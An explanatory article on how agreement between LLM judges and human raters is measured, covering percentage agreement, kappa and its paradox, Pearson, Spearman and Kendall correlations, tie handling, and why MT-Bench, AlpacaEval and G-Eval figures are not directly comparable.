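# How agreement between LLM evaluators and people is measured, and why MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and G-Eval figures cannot be compared directly

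## What does it mean to say that an automatic evaluator agrees with people?

Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models (LLMs) to compare chatbots and other models that produce text. They give an LLM a question with one answer or two competing answers, and ask for a score or a verdict. This is called LLM-as-a-judge. The *judge* is the LLM that gives the verdict. The *evaluator* is the whole procedure, which consists of the judge, its prompt and the rule that turns its output into a score. A *system* is a model whose answers the evaluator assesses. An *item* is a single answer, or a pair of answers to the same question, that the judge assesses.

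An evaluator is useful only so far as its verdicts resemble those of people, so its developers usually publish a figure for how well the two agree. Three of these figures turn up again and again:

- In 85% of the cases where GPT-4 and a human labeller each named a winner between two chatbot answers, they named the same one, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).
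- The order in which AlpacaEval ranks systems, after a correction for the length of their answers, has a correlation of 0.98 with their order on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models.
- GPT-4's marks for single news summaries had a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of the same summaries, averaged over four criteria, in Liu, Iter and colleagues' *G-Eval* (2023).

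Both correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare two orderings and run from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (the reverse order). The 85% is a share of matching choices, the 0.98 compares two rankings of models, and the 0.514 compares scores for individual texts. Readers can't use the three numbers to work out which judge is best, and in fact a version of GPT-4 did the judging in all three cases.

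### Why a language model does the judging

A short program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the tasks in MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, and a good answer may share very few. On the summaries that Liu and colleagues used, three versions of ROUGE had average correlations of only 0.17 to 0.21 with human ratings.

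Tests with fixed answers also miss much of what users notice. Zheng and colleagues trained the small model LLaMA-7B further on about 3,000 conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while its average mark on MT-Bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. GPT-4 gave the MT-Bench marks, so the example depends on GPT-4 being a reliable judge, but it shows that the two kinds of test can differ widely in how much improvement they measure.

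People could do all this judging themselves, but they cost more and take longer. AlpacaEval reports that crowd workers took about ten hours to make a thousand comparisons, at a cost of $300, while an evaluator using GPT-4 as the judge took 24 minutes and cost under $14.

### A score or a choice

In the simpler format, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. One version of MT-Bench uses a scale from 1 to 10, and G-Eval scores each criterion, such as coherence or fluency, from 1 to 5. LLMs tend to return whole numbers and to favour one of them, often the 3 on a five-point scale, so many texts get the same score. To avoid this, G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4, the text receives 3.4.

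The other format is a choice between two answers. MT-Bench's prompt lets the judge choose A, B or a tie. AlpacaEval's prompt has no tie option, but the point is split if the two texts are identical. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so AlpacaEval randomises the order. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues ran the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. A "tie" in MT-Bench can therefore mean either that GPT-4 judged the answers equally good or that its verdict changed when the order was swapped.

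When judges choose between two systems' answers, the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 1,225 for fifty. The usual solution is to compare every system with one fixed opponent, the *baseline*. A system's *win rate* is the share of prompts on which its answer beats the baseline's. In the first version of AlpacaEval, the baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, against which GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% and the small open model Alpaca-7B had 26.5%. AlpacaEval 2.0 changed the judge and replaced the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo, a much harder opponent, so one can infer little about a win rate in one version from a win rate in the other.

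An evaluator's agreement rate can depend heavily on whether it counts as a disagreement when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, compared human and LLM preferences on 150 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as the human annotators in 63.7% of cases and picked the opposite winner in only 10%. Its agreement rate is therefore 64% if such ties count as disagreements and 90% if only opposite winners do. Two human annotators gave the same verdict in just 44.0% of cases and also picked opposite winners in 10%.

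### What the human labels are

The people whose judgments go into an agreement figure vary just as much. MT-Bench's 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues count as experts. AlpacaEval relied on paid crowd workers. Chatbot Arena takes unpaid votes from anyone who visits.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the site's user votes with expert judgments. They had graduate students at Berkeley relabel a random sample of "battles" (one prompt, two anonymous answers, one vote), using a search engine to check facts. These experts agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79% for one pair of models and 90% for another. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the voters' lower agreement to factual errors the voters had missed. The experts disagreed with one another mostly on prompts with no right answer.

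A single person's vote is also a noisy standard to measure against. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had LLM judges re-evaluate 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles. Where three low-cost judges from different companies all named a winner, all three contradicted the human voter in 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% that would be expected if their disagreements with the voter were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked an answer that most readers would have found worse, but it is impossible to tell which with only one vote per battle.

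Collecting several votes on each item helps, and many studies then take the majority or median as the human label. Human-human agreement is the natural standard of comparison for a judge, but a judge can exceed it just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Two of them picked at random agree one time in three, while a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people and matches the majority label.

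A pooled label also hides how much people differed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines human ratings in software engineering. For one dataset, six people used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate the notes that programmers attach to code changes. All six gave the same rating for how well a note described the change in only 8.5% of cases, and on nearly half of the notes their ratings were two or more points apart. He and colleagues argue that a single correct rating may not exist for subjective criteria like these. If so, a judge whose score differs from the median rating on such an item hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

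Ratings also have the weakness that people's standards change over time, a problem that preferences seem mostly to avoid. Voters on Chatbot Arena can choose a winner, call a tie or declare both answers bad, and the last option is effectively a rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. A human rating from 2023 may therefore not mean the same thing as one from 2024, even for the same answer.

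### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads two answers and votes before the site reveals which models wrote them. The site at first used Elo, the chess system, which moves points from loser to winner after each game and moves more of them after an upset. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which takes all the votes together and gives each system a strength *s* such that

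P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time, and a system with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time. The site's software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can use shared opponents to rank two systems that have never been compared directly. The change made the ratings significantly more stable, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. Arena has since counted more than 82 million votes. The ranking is still an average over everyone who voted, and *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects that such averages treat users as if they all wanted the same thing.

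### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

"Agreement" can answer two questions. Does the evaluator judge individual items as people do? And does it rank whole systems as people do?

Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, buy a loaf from each of two bakeries, North and South, on ten mornings and note which loaf they prefer. Ann prefers North's loaf on the first seven mornings, and Ben prefers it on the last seven. They agree on only four mornings, fewer than the five expected if each had tossed a coin. Yet both would name North as the better bakery, because each preferred its loaf on seven of the ten mornings.

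Two people can also agree on most of the loaves but prefer different bakeries overall. Say Ann prefers North on six of the ten mornings. Ben agrees with her on eight mornings, but on the other two he picks South where she picked North, which puts South ahead six to four in his total. They agree on 80% of the loaves but not on which bakery is better. Disagreements add up in the totals when they all favor the same bakery, and cancel out when they favor each bakery equally often.

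The 85% from MT-Bench and the 0.514 from G-Eval measure *item-level agreement*, or how well the evaluator agrees with people about individual outputs. The 0.98 from AlpacaEval is a *system-level correlation*, which measures agreement about whole systems.

AlpacaEval's documentation contains a real example of the gap. Alongside the LLM judges, it lists a rule that always picks the longer answer. This rule matched the majority of crowd workers on 62.2% of items, not far behind a single crowd worker, who matched the majority of the others on 65.7%. But the rule's ranking of systems had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking. AlpacaEval's developers had just nine systems for this and warn that the correlation is not very reliable, so the exact value deserves little weight, but the contrast is still clear.

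Han and Kim measured both things on the same battles, with judges current in late 2026. Their item-level measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement one would expect by chance and 1 for complete agreement. For systems they used Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so one can translate each tau into a number of pairs that the judge put the wrong way round:

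| Judge | Agreement on items (kappa) | Agreement on ranking (tau) | Pairs of systems in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Every judge here looks poor when compared with the voters item by item, partly because of the set-up. Each human label is a single vote, and Han and Kim left out battles where the voter called a tie but let the judges call ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Two of the judges still ranked the systems almost exactly as the voters did. The judges that did better on items also did better on the ranking, but kappa doesn't show how many pairs of systems a judge will put in the wrong order. A kappa of 0.30 went with only two such pairs, and a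 small drop in kappa, from 0.27 to 0.22, went with four more.

Collecting more verdicts helps only with disagreements that cancel out. Han and Kim measured how many verdicts a judge needed to reliably find the same winner as the voters on the 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, fewer than the voters needed on some of them. Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size tried, up to 100 verdicts, because it leaned towards the other system or was too evenly split.

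## How are percentage agreement, kappa and correlations calculated, and what does each leave out?

Suppose that three systems, A, B and C, each answer the same three prompts, and that people score every answer. On each prompt, they give A a 1, B a 2 and C a 3. An LLM judge scores the same nine answers and makes two mistakes, putting B above C on prompt 1 and A above B on prompt 2.

| | A | B | C |
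|---|---|---|---|
| People, on every prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge, prompt 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge, prompt 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Judge, prompt 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge, mean | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

Four correct calculations from the same nine judgements give different figures for how well this judge agrees with people. The correlation between the systems' mean scores is 1.00. The Spearman correlation, calculated for each prompt and then averaged, is 0.67, and Kendall's tau, averaged in the same way, is 0.56. The judge prefers the same answer as people in seven of the nine pairs of answers to the same prompt, or 78%.

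### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. The judge gives the same score as people to five of the nine answers, so its percentage agreement on scores is 56%. On pairs it is 78%. Part of the difference is due to chance, because a rater who guesses among three scores is right a third of the time, while one who guesses which of two answers is better is right half the time.

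Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater used the labels as often as before but assigned them at random. p_e is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of items to which one rater gave it by the share to which the other did, then adding up the products. In the example, both raters gave each score to a third of the answers, so p_e is 3 × (1/3 × 1/3), or 0.33. Kappa is then (0.56 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.33, so the observed agreement is a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

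Neither measure depends on how far apart two scores are. A judge that gives a 3 where people gave a 1 loses no more than one that gives a 2. For scores on a scale, researchers therefore often use a weighted kappa, which sets a penalty for each disagreement and compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is either the difference between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). The judge's four wrong scores are all off by one point, so weighting raises its kappa from 0.33 to 0.50 with linear weights and 0.67 with quadratic weights. If a paper reports "kappa" for a five-point scale without naming the weights, readers can't tell which version it used, and the choice can double the figure.

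### When one label dominates

Kappa can be close to zero, or even negative, for two raters who agree on nearly everything. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) worked through small invented cases in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, three of which appear below. Each can be read as a person and an LLM judge sorting the same 100 answers into acceptable and unacceptable.

| Both accept | Only the person accepts | Only the judge accepts | Both reject | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 |
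|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the middle row, the person accepts 90 answers and the judge accepts 85. If both accepted answers at random at those rates, they would agree on about 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of them. Their actual agreement is 85%, which is 7 percentage points above chance out of a possible 22, so kappa is 7/22 = 0.32. The judge in the top row also has 85% agreement, but chance agreement there is only 50%, so kappa is 35/50 = 0.70.

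Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990, and it is now called the kappa paradox. It occurs regularly in work with LLMs. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings for the form of summaries were identical on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. Weighting made no difference, because almost all the ratings fell into one category.

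Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa. The simplest, PABAK, sets chance agreement between two labels at 50% regardless of which labels the raters chose, which gives 2p_o − 1. Gwet's AC1, in the last column of the table, keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of items accepted, averaged over the two raters. It can't exceed 50%, and it falls as the split between the labels becomes more uneven. In the middle row q is 0.875, so chance agreement is 22%, compared with 78% under kappa.

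The choice of coefficient can matter a great deal with real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three reviewers note whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same label to 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a paper on LLM judges, reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa in its main results because its sets of human labels are skewed by design.

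This is reasonable if the question is whether two people read the instructions in the same way, but much less so for a judge used to catch bad answers. In the bottom row of the table, the judge accepted all five answers that the person rejected and rejected five others, yet its AC1 is 0.89. The kappa of −0.05 is the better summary, because the judge showed no ability to find what the person objected to. Still, five rejected answers provide very little evidence either way, so a low kappa on data like this isn't proof that the judge is poor.

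Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each label, which seems more useful than any single corrected number because it shows which labels the judge is good for. The agreement for a label is twice the number of items to which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. This gives 95% for "acceptable" and 0% for "unacceptable" in the bottom row, 91% and 40% in the middle row, and 84% and 86% in the top row.

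The paradox also makes it risky to compare kappas from different datasets. The judges in the top two rows agree with the person equally often, but one has more than twice the other's kappa. Common descriptions of kappa values, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, don't account for how the labels are distributed.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's tau

Correlations measure whether two sets of scores or rankings rise and fall together, which they can do without being equal.

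The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

where x_i and y_i are the two raters' scores for item i, and x̄ and ȳ are each rater's mean. On prompt 1 people's scores differ from their mean by −1, 0 and 1, and the judge's by −1, 1 and 0. The products add up to 1, each set of squares adds up to 2, and r is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50.

Pearson correlation ignores a constant offset because its formula subtracts each rater's own mean. If people score three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a judge scores them two points higher, at 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the judge never matches people's scores. Percentage agreement is 0% and kappa is −0.13. Pearson correlation also ignores a difference in scale. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, a guide to handling numerical data, gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which are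 perfectly correlated but hardly ever the same number.

The offset doesn't affect how systems are ranked, since it raises every system's score equally. It does matter if the score itself has consequences, for example if a company publishes only answers that get a 4 or more. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) checked 54 LLM judges for this. The judges and three people compared answers with reference answers on nearly 2,000 items. Thirty-six of the judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average. Only 27 of those also had a kappa about as high as the people had with one another, or higher, so a quarter of the judges that passed the correlation test failed the test of giving the same scores.

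Pearson correlations are also sensitive to outliers. In *Ties Matter*, a paper on evaluating machine translation, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one outlier to a set of noisy invented scores. The Pearson correlation became 0.99, while Kendall's tau for the same data was 0.82. One very bad system among several similar ones can have the same effect on a system-level correlation, because any evaluator that scores the bad system far below the others will get a high correlation.

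The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no scores are tied, there is a shortcut:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. On prompt 1 the ranks of B and C are each off by one, so ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.50. That equals the Pearson correlation here only because the scores in the example are already ranks. If a judge gives 1, 2 and 5 where people give 1, 2 and 3, Pearson is 0.96 and Spearman is 1. With Spearman, it makes no difference how much better one answer is than the next, as long as the order is right. The shortcut fails when there are ties, which LLM judges produce in large numbers. One then gives tied items the average of the ranks they share and uses Pearson's formula.

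Kendall's tau counts pairs. A pair of items is *concordant* if both raters put the same one higher and *discordant* if they disagree. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. On prompt 1 the judge has two pairs right and one wrong, so τ is 1/3. Prompt 2 gives the same result and prompt 3 gives 1, which makes the average 0.56.

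When no pairs are tied, tau is percentage agreement on another scale. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives the conversion, in which tau is twice the share of pairs in the right order, minus 1. If seven of nine pairs are in the right order, tau is 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56. PABAK uses the same formula, so one can think of tau as pairwise agreement adjusted for 50% chance agreement.

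Tau is often lower than Spearman for the same rankings, so a tau of 0.56 from one paper and a Spearman correlation of 0.67 from another may describe equally good judges or, as in the example, the same judge. Tau also falls by the same amount for every reversed pair, whether the two systems are nearly equal or far apart. Spearman uses squared rank differences, so moving one system from first place to last lowers it much more than several swaps between neighbours.

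### Three ways to combine many prompts

With several systems and several prompts, one also has to decide which numbers go into the formula. There are three common choices:

- *Per prompt, then averaged.* Calculate one correlation for the answers to each prompt, and take the mean of these correlations.
- *Pooled.* Put all the answers to all the prompts in one list and calculate a single correlation.
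- *Over system means.* Average each system's scores over all prompts, and correlate the judge's averages with people's.

For the nine answers in the example the results are:

| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt, then averaged | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Pooled | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Over system means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The pooled tau depends on how one treats ties; this is the version called tau-b.)

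The per-prompt and pooled results are nearly the same here, but they can differ. Suppose the judge adds two points to every score on prompt 3, giving 3, 4 and 5. The order on each prompt is unchanged, so the average Spearman correlation is still 0.67. Every system gains equally, so the correlation over system means is still 1.00. The pooled Pearson correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.44, because C's answer to prompt 1 now has a lower score than A's answer to prompt 3. Pooling can also raise a judge's correlation. If some prompts are hard for every system, the judge can get a higher pooled correlation just by giving low scores to the bad answers on those prompts.

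Which of these matters depends on what the judge is used for. Someone picking the best of several answers to one question needs a high per-prompt correlation. A pooled correlation is closer to filtering a mixed set of answers by score, though it still doesn't detect a constant offset. Someone choosing between systems needs the means.

System means usually give by far the highest correlation, because averaging reduces noise. In the three-prompt example, the judge scores B a point too high on prompt 1 and a point too low on prompt 2, so B's mean is exactly right. Suppose people rate one system 0.2 points above another on average, and the judge's estimate of this gap on a single prompt has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The judge then puts the two systems in the right order on only 58% of prompts. If the errors are also independent, averaging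 over 100 prompts cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 points, and the two means come out in the right order 98% of the time. Averaging would not remove a bias towards one system.

Averaging can have a large effect on correlations. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to rate SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems summarize 100 news articles. ChatGPT's relevance scores had a Spearman correlation with experts' ratings of 0.43 per article, 0.45 pooled and 0.90 over system means. With a longer prompt that included definitions and instructions, the correlation per article fell only from 0.43 to 0.40, but the correlation over system means fell from 0.90 to −0.08. Such a large difference between the two drops is strange and may have a mundane cause, such as unusable responses, but the problem could not be seen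 from the correlation per article. Correlations over system means are also imprecise because they are calculated from only 16 points, or fewer.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, with 32 evaluators and six datasets of summaries, stories, translations and other texts. It included a fourth method, which takes one system at a time and measures whether the evaluator scores that system's better outputs above its worse ones. When GPT-4 Turbo scored texts from 1 to 5, its correlation with people's scores averaged 0.92 over system means, 0.51 pooled and 0.31 within one system. The older word-counting metric ROUGE-1 averaged 0.53 over system means and −0.02 within one system, so it ranked systems moderately well but, on average, did not separate a system's better texts from its worse ones.

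Papers use different names for these methods. Gao, Ruan and colleagues call one of them "sample level", Gao, Hu and colleagues call it "input level", and Deutsch and colleagues call it "group-by-item". Gao, Hu and colleagues use "item level" to mean the correlation within one system, so a reader who takes it for a per-prompt figure will compare the wrong numbers.

The choice of method also affects which evaluator ranks highest. To test how stable each method's ranking was, Gao, Hu and colleagues randomly split each dataset in half, ranked the evaluators on each half and compared the two rankings, repeating this 1,000 times. With a pooled Pearson correlation, the two rankings had an average tau of 0.77. With a Spearman correlation over system means, the average was 0.49, so about a quarter of the pairs of evaluators changed order between halves. The pooled correlation was more stable, but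 it can't replace a system-level correlation when the goal is to rank systems. Even then, a small lead in system-level Spearman correlation is weak evidence that one evaluator is better than another.

### How ties enter

When a judge compares two answers, ties can be counted as a third label, or any item that a rater called a tie can be left out. The percentages can differ widely. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement is 64% with ties counted and 90% with them left out. The chance level also changes, from about a third for three equally common labels to a half for two. MT-Bench has a figure for each approach, and mixing them causes confusion. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench to chance. But with the chance level they give, one third, 85% agreement would produce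 a kappa of 0.78, so chance explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because their percentage excludes the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them.

For Kendall's tau there are several formulas. Let T_h be the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, T_m the number tied only in the judge's scores, and T_hm the number tied in both. The two standard versions are

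tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

Tau-a counts tied pairs in the denominator but not in the numerator, so ties pull the result towards zero. Pooling the nine answers from the example gives 36 pairs, of which 18 are concordant, 2 are discordant and 16 are tied on at least one side. Tau-a is (18 − 2)/36 = 0.44. Even a judge that copied people's scores exactly would only reach 0.75, because people gave both answers the same score in nine of the pairs. Tau-b adjusts for this, so the copying judge gets 1 and the judge in the example gets 0.59. Dropping every tied pair gives (18 − 2)/20 = 0.80. The Workshop on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly comparison of translation evaluators, used four formulas for tau between 2010 and 2022.

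None of these measures gives a judge credit for recognizing that two texts are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, matching all the ties but reversing the last pair. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no ties.

| Measure | Evaluator that finds the ties | Evaluator that never ties |
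|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| tau with all ties dropped | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Share of pairs correct, counting shared ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Deutsch and colleagues propose the last measure, which is ordinary percentage agreement on pairs with "equal" as a permitted answer. On its own, it would be unfair to evaluators that produce decimal scores, because they almost never tie. For these evaluators, they add a step called *tie calibration*, which counts score differences below a cut-off as ties and uses the cut-off that gives the highest agreement.

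Whether to reward ties depends on how much one trusts them. Deutsch and colleagues worked with expert translators who counted errors, and two translations without errors are tied by that measure. But Gao, Hu and colleagues point out that two summaries that both scored 3 out of 5 may not be equally good.

Ties are a bigger problem for LLM judges than for older metrics. On English-to-German translations, people's scores were tied for 53% of pairs. Scores from GPT-4 prompted for a score were tied for 70%, while those from COMET-22, a model trained to predict quality as a decimal number, were tied for 1%. Finer scores improve only some measures of agreement. When Gao, Hu and colleagues averaged ten sampled scores from GPT-4 Turbo for each text instead of taking one, the share of ties fell from 45% to 18%. The pooled correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.55, but the correlation over system means stayed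 at 0.92. In G-Eval, probability-weighted scores had a higher Spearman correlation with people's scores than whole-number scores did, but a lower Kendall's tau, which Liu and colleagues attributed to ties.

If all the scores in a group are the same, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. In the example, people gave system A a 1 on every prompt, so the correlation within system A is undefined. In practice researchers drop such groups from the average, so the average can rise without the evaluator's scores getting any better. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by taking the scores of Metric-X, one of the best translation evaluators of 2022, and rounding them into a few wide bands. Translations of similar quality then got the same score, the most difficult groups became undefined and dropped out, and the average tau-b rose by a wide margin, even though the rounding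 had only made the scores coarser.

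## What does MT-Bench's figure of over 80% agreement measure?

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The 85% figure for MT-Bench counts only the cases where GPT-4 and the person both picked a winner, which excludes more than a third of the votes. The answers being judged came from six systems of very unequal quality.

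### How the study worked

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, STEM and humanities. In one maths question, the model must first find the value of a cubic function at x = 2 and then find where the function equals zero. The answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

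The 58 labellers each judged at least 20 questions and earned $20 for every 20. For each question, they saw two anonymous answers, voted for one or for a tie, and then did the same for the second turn. For some questions, such as those on maths and reasoning, they could also see a reference solution. This produced about 3,000 votes, which LMSYS (2023) later released.

GPT-4 judged the same answers both in pairs and one at a time. If its verdict on a pair changed when the order of the answers was swapped, Zheng and colleagues counted the result as a tie. They converted the single-answer scores into wins and ties.

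Two details of the voting may have affected the results. The instructions asked labellers to use the tie button sparingly, while GPT-4's prompt did not, and the swapping rule gave GPT-4 extra ties. Whenever a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page also showed GPT-4's explanation and asked if it was reasonable. Labellers said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But people may also give way to a fluent explanation, and reading several may have moved labellers towards GPT-4's criteria in later votes. The paper doesn't say whether the agreement figures include changed votes.

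### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as a probability. Pick a question at random, then pick one judge of each type at random, and see if the two gave the same verdict. For human-human agreement, the two judges are two different people. There are two setups, one with all votes and one with only those where both sides named a winner (numbers of votes in brackets):

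| | All votes, turn 1 | All votes, turn 2 | No ties, turn 1 | No ties, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% (1,343) | 66% (1,325) | 85% (859) | 85% (864) |
| GPT-4 (single answer) and a person | 60% (1,280) | 59% (1,285) | 85% (739) | 84% (776) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 67% (707) | 81% (479) | 82% (474) |

The well-known 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes, leaving out 36%. The single-answer version leaves out 42%.

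The percentages and vote counts together reveal what happened in the missing votes. GPT-4 and a person named the same winner in about 730 cases (85% of 859) and gave the same verdict of any kind in about 886 (66% of 1,343), so they must have agreed on a tie in about 156. The same arithmetic works for Claude-v1 as the judge and for pairs of people:

| Verdicts on the first turn | GPT-4 and a person | Claude-v1 and a person | Two people |
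|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 41% | 54% |
| Both call a tie | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Only one calls a tie | 24% | 39% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 7% | 13% |

(Each share could be off by about a point, because the published percentages are rounded.)

GPT-4 contradicted people outright in only a tenth of cases, slightly less often than people contradicted one another. But agreement without ties is a poor measure of a judge. Claude-v1 matched GPT-4's 85% agreement once ties were left out, although it named the same winner as a person in only 41% of all cases. Its verdicts often changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The swapping rule turned those verdicts into ties, and the calculation then dropped them. A judge can therefore raise its agreement without ties by failing to reach a stable verdict on the hard cases.

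The pattern was the same on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users in 87% of cases, Claude in 84% and GPT-3.5 in 83%. With ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Zheng and colleagues noted this pattern and wrote that GPT-4's advantage was that it named a winner in more cases.

### What the figures come to as kappas

Zheng and colleagues give the chance rates, 33% with ties and 50% without, next to their results, so one can put them into the formula for kappa:

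- with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49
- without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

After correcting for chance, agreement between two people on the first turn is 0.45 in the first calculation and 0.62 in the second. Chance explains part of the difference between 66% and 85%, but a large gap remains after the correction because the second calculation uses an easier set of items.

These kappas are approximate because the chance agreement rates of 33% and 50% are based on all labels being equally common. In the first-turn votes, ties made up about 24% of the combined verdicts from GPT-4 and people. If the rest were split evenly between the two answers, chance agreement would be about 35% and the kappa 0.48, so the approximation has little effect on the result.

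Later work supports the estimate that includes ties. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) used 120 MT-Bench items labelled by three experts, who agreed with one another 66% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.49. In 2026, Norman and colleagues re-scored 21 newer judges on the MT-Bench votes and found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 for all of them.

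### The systems being compared set the figure

Zheng and colleagues also calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of systems, excluding ties. Agreement rose from about 70% for systems with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. This is to be expected, since it is easier to pick the better answer when the difference in quality is large.

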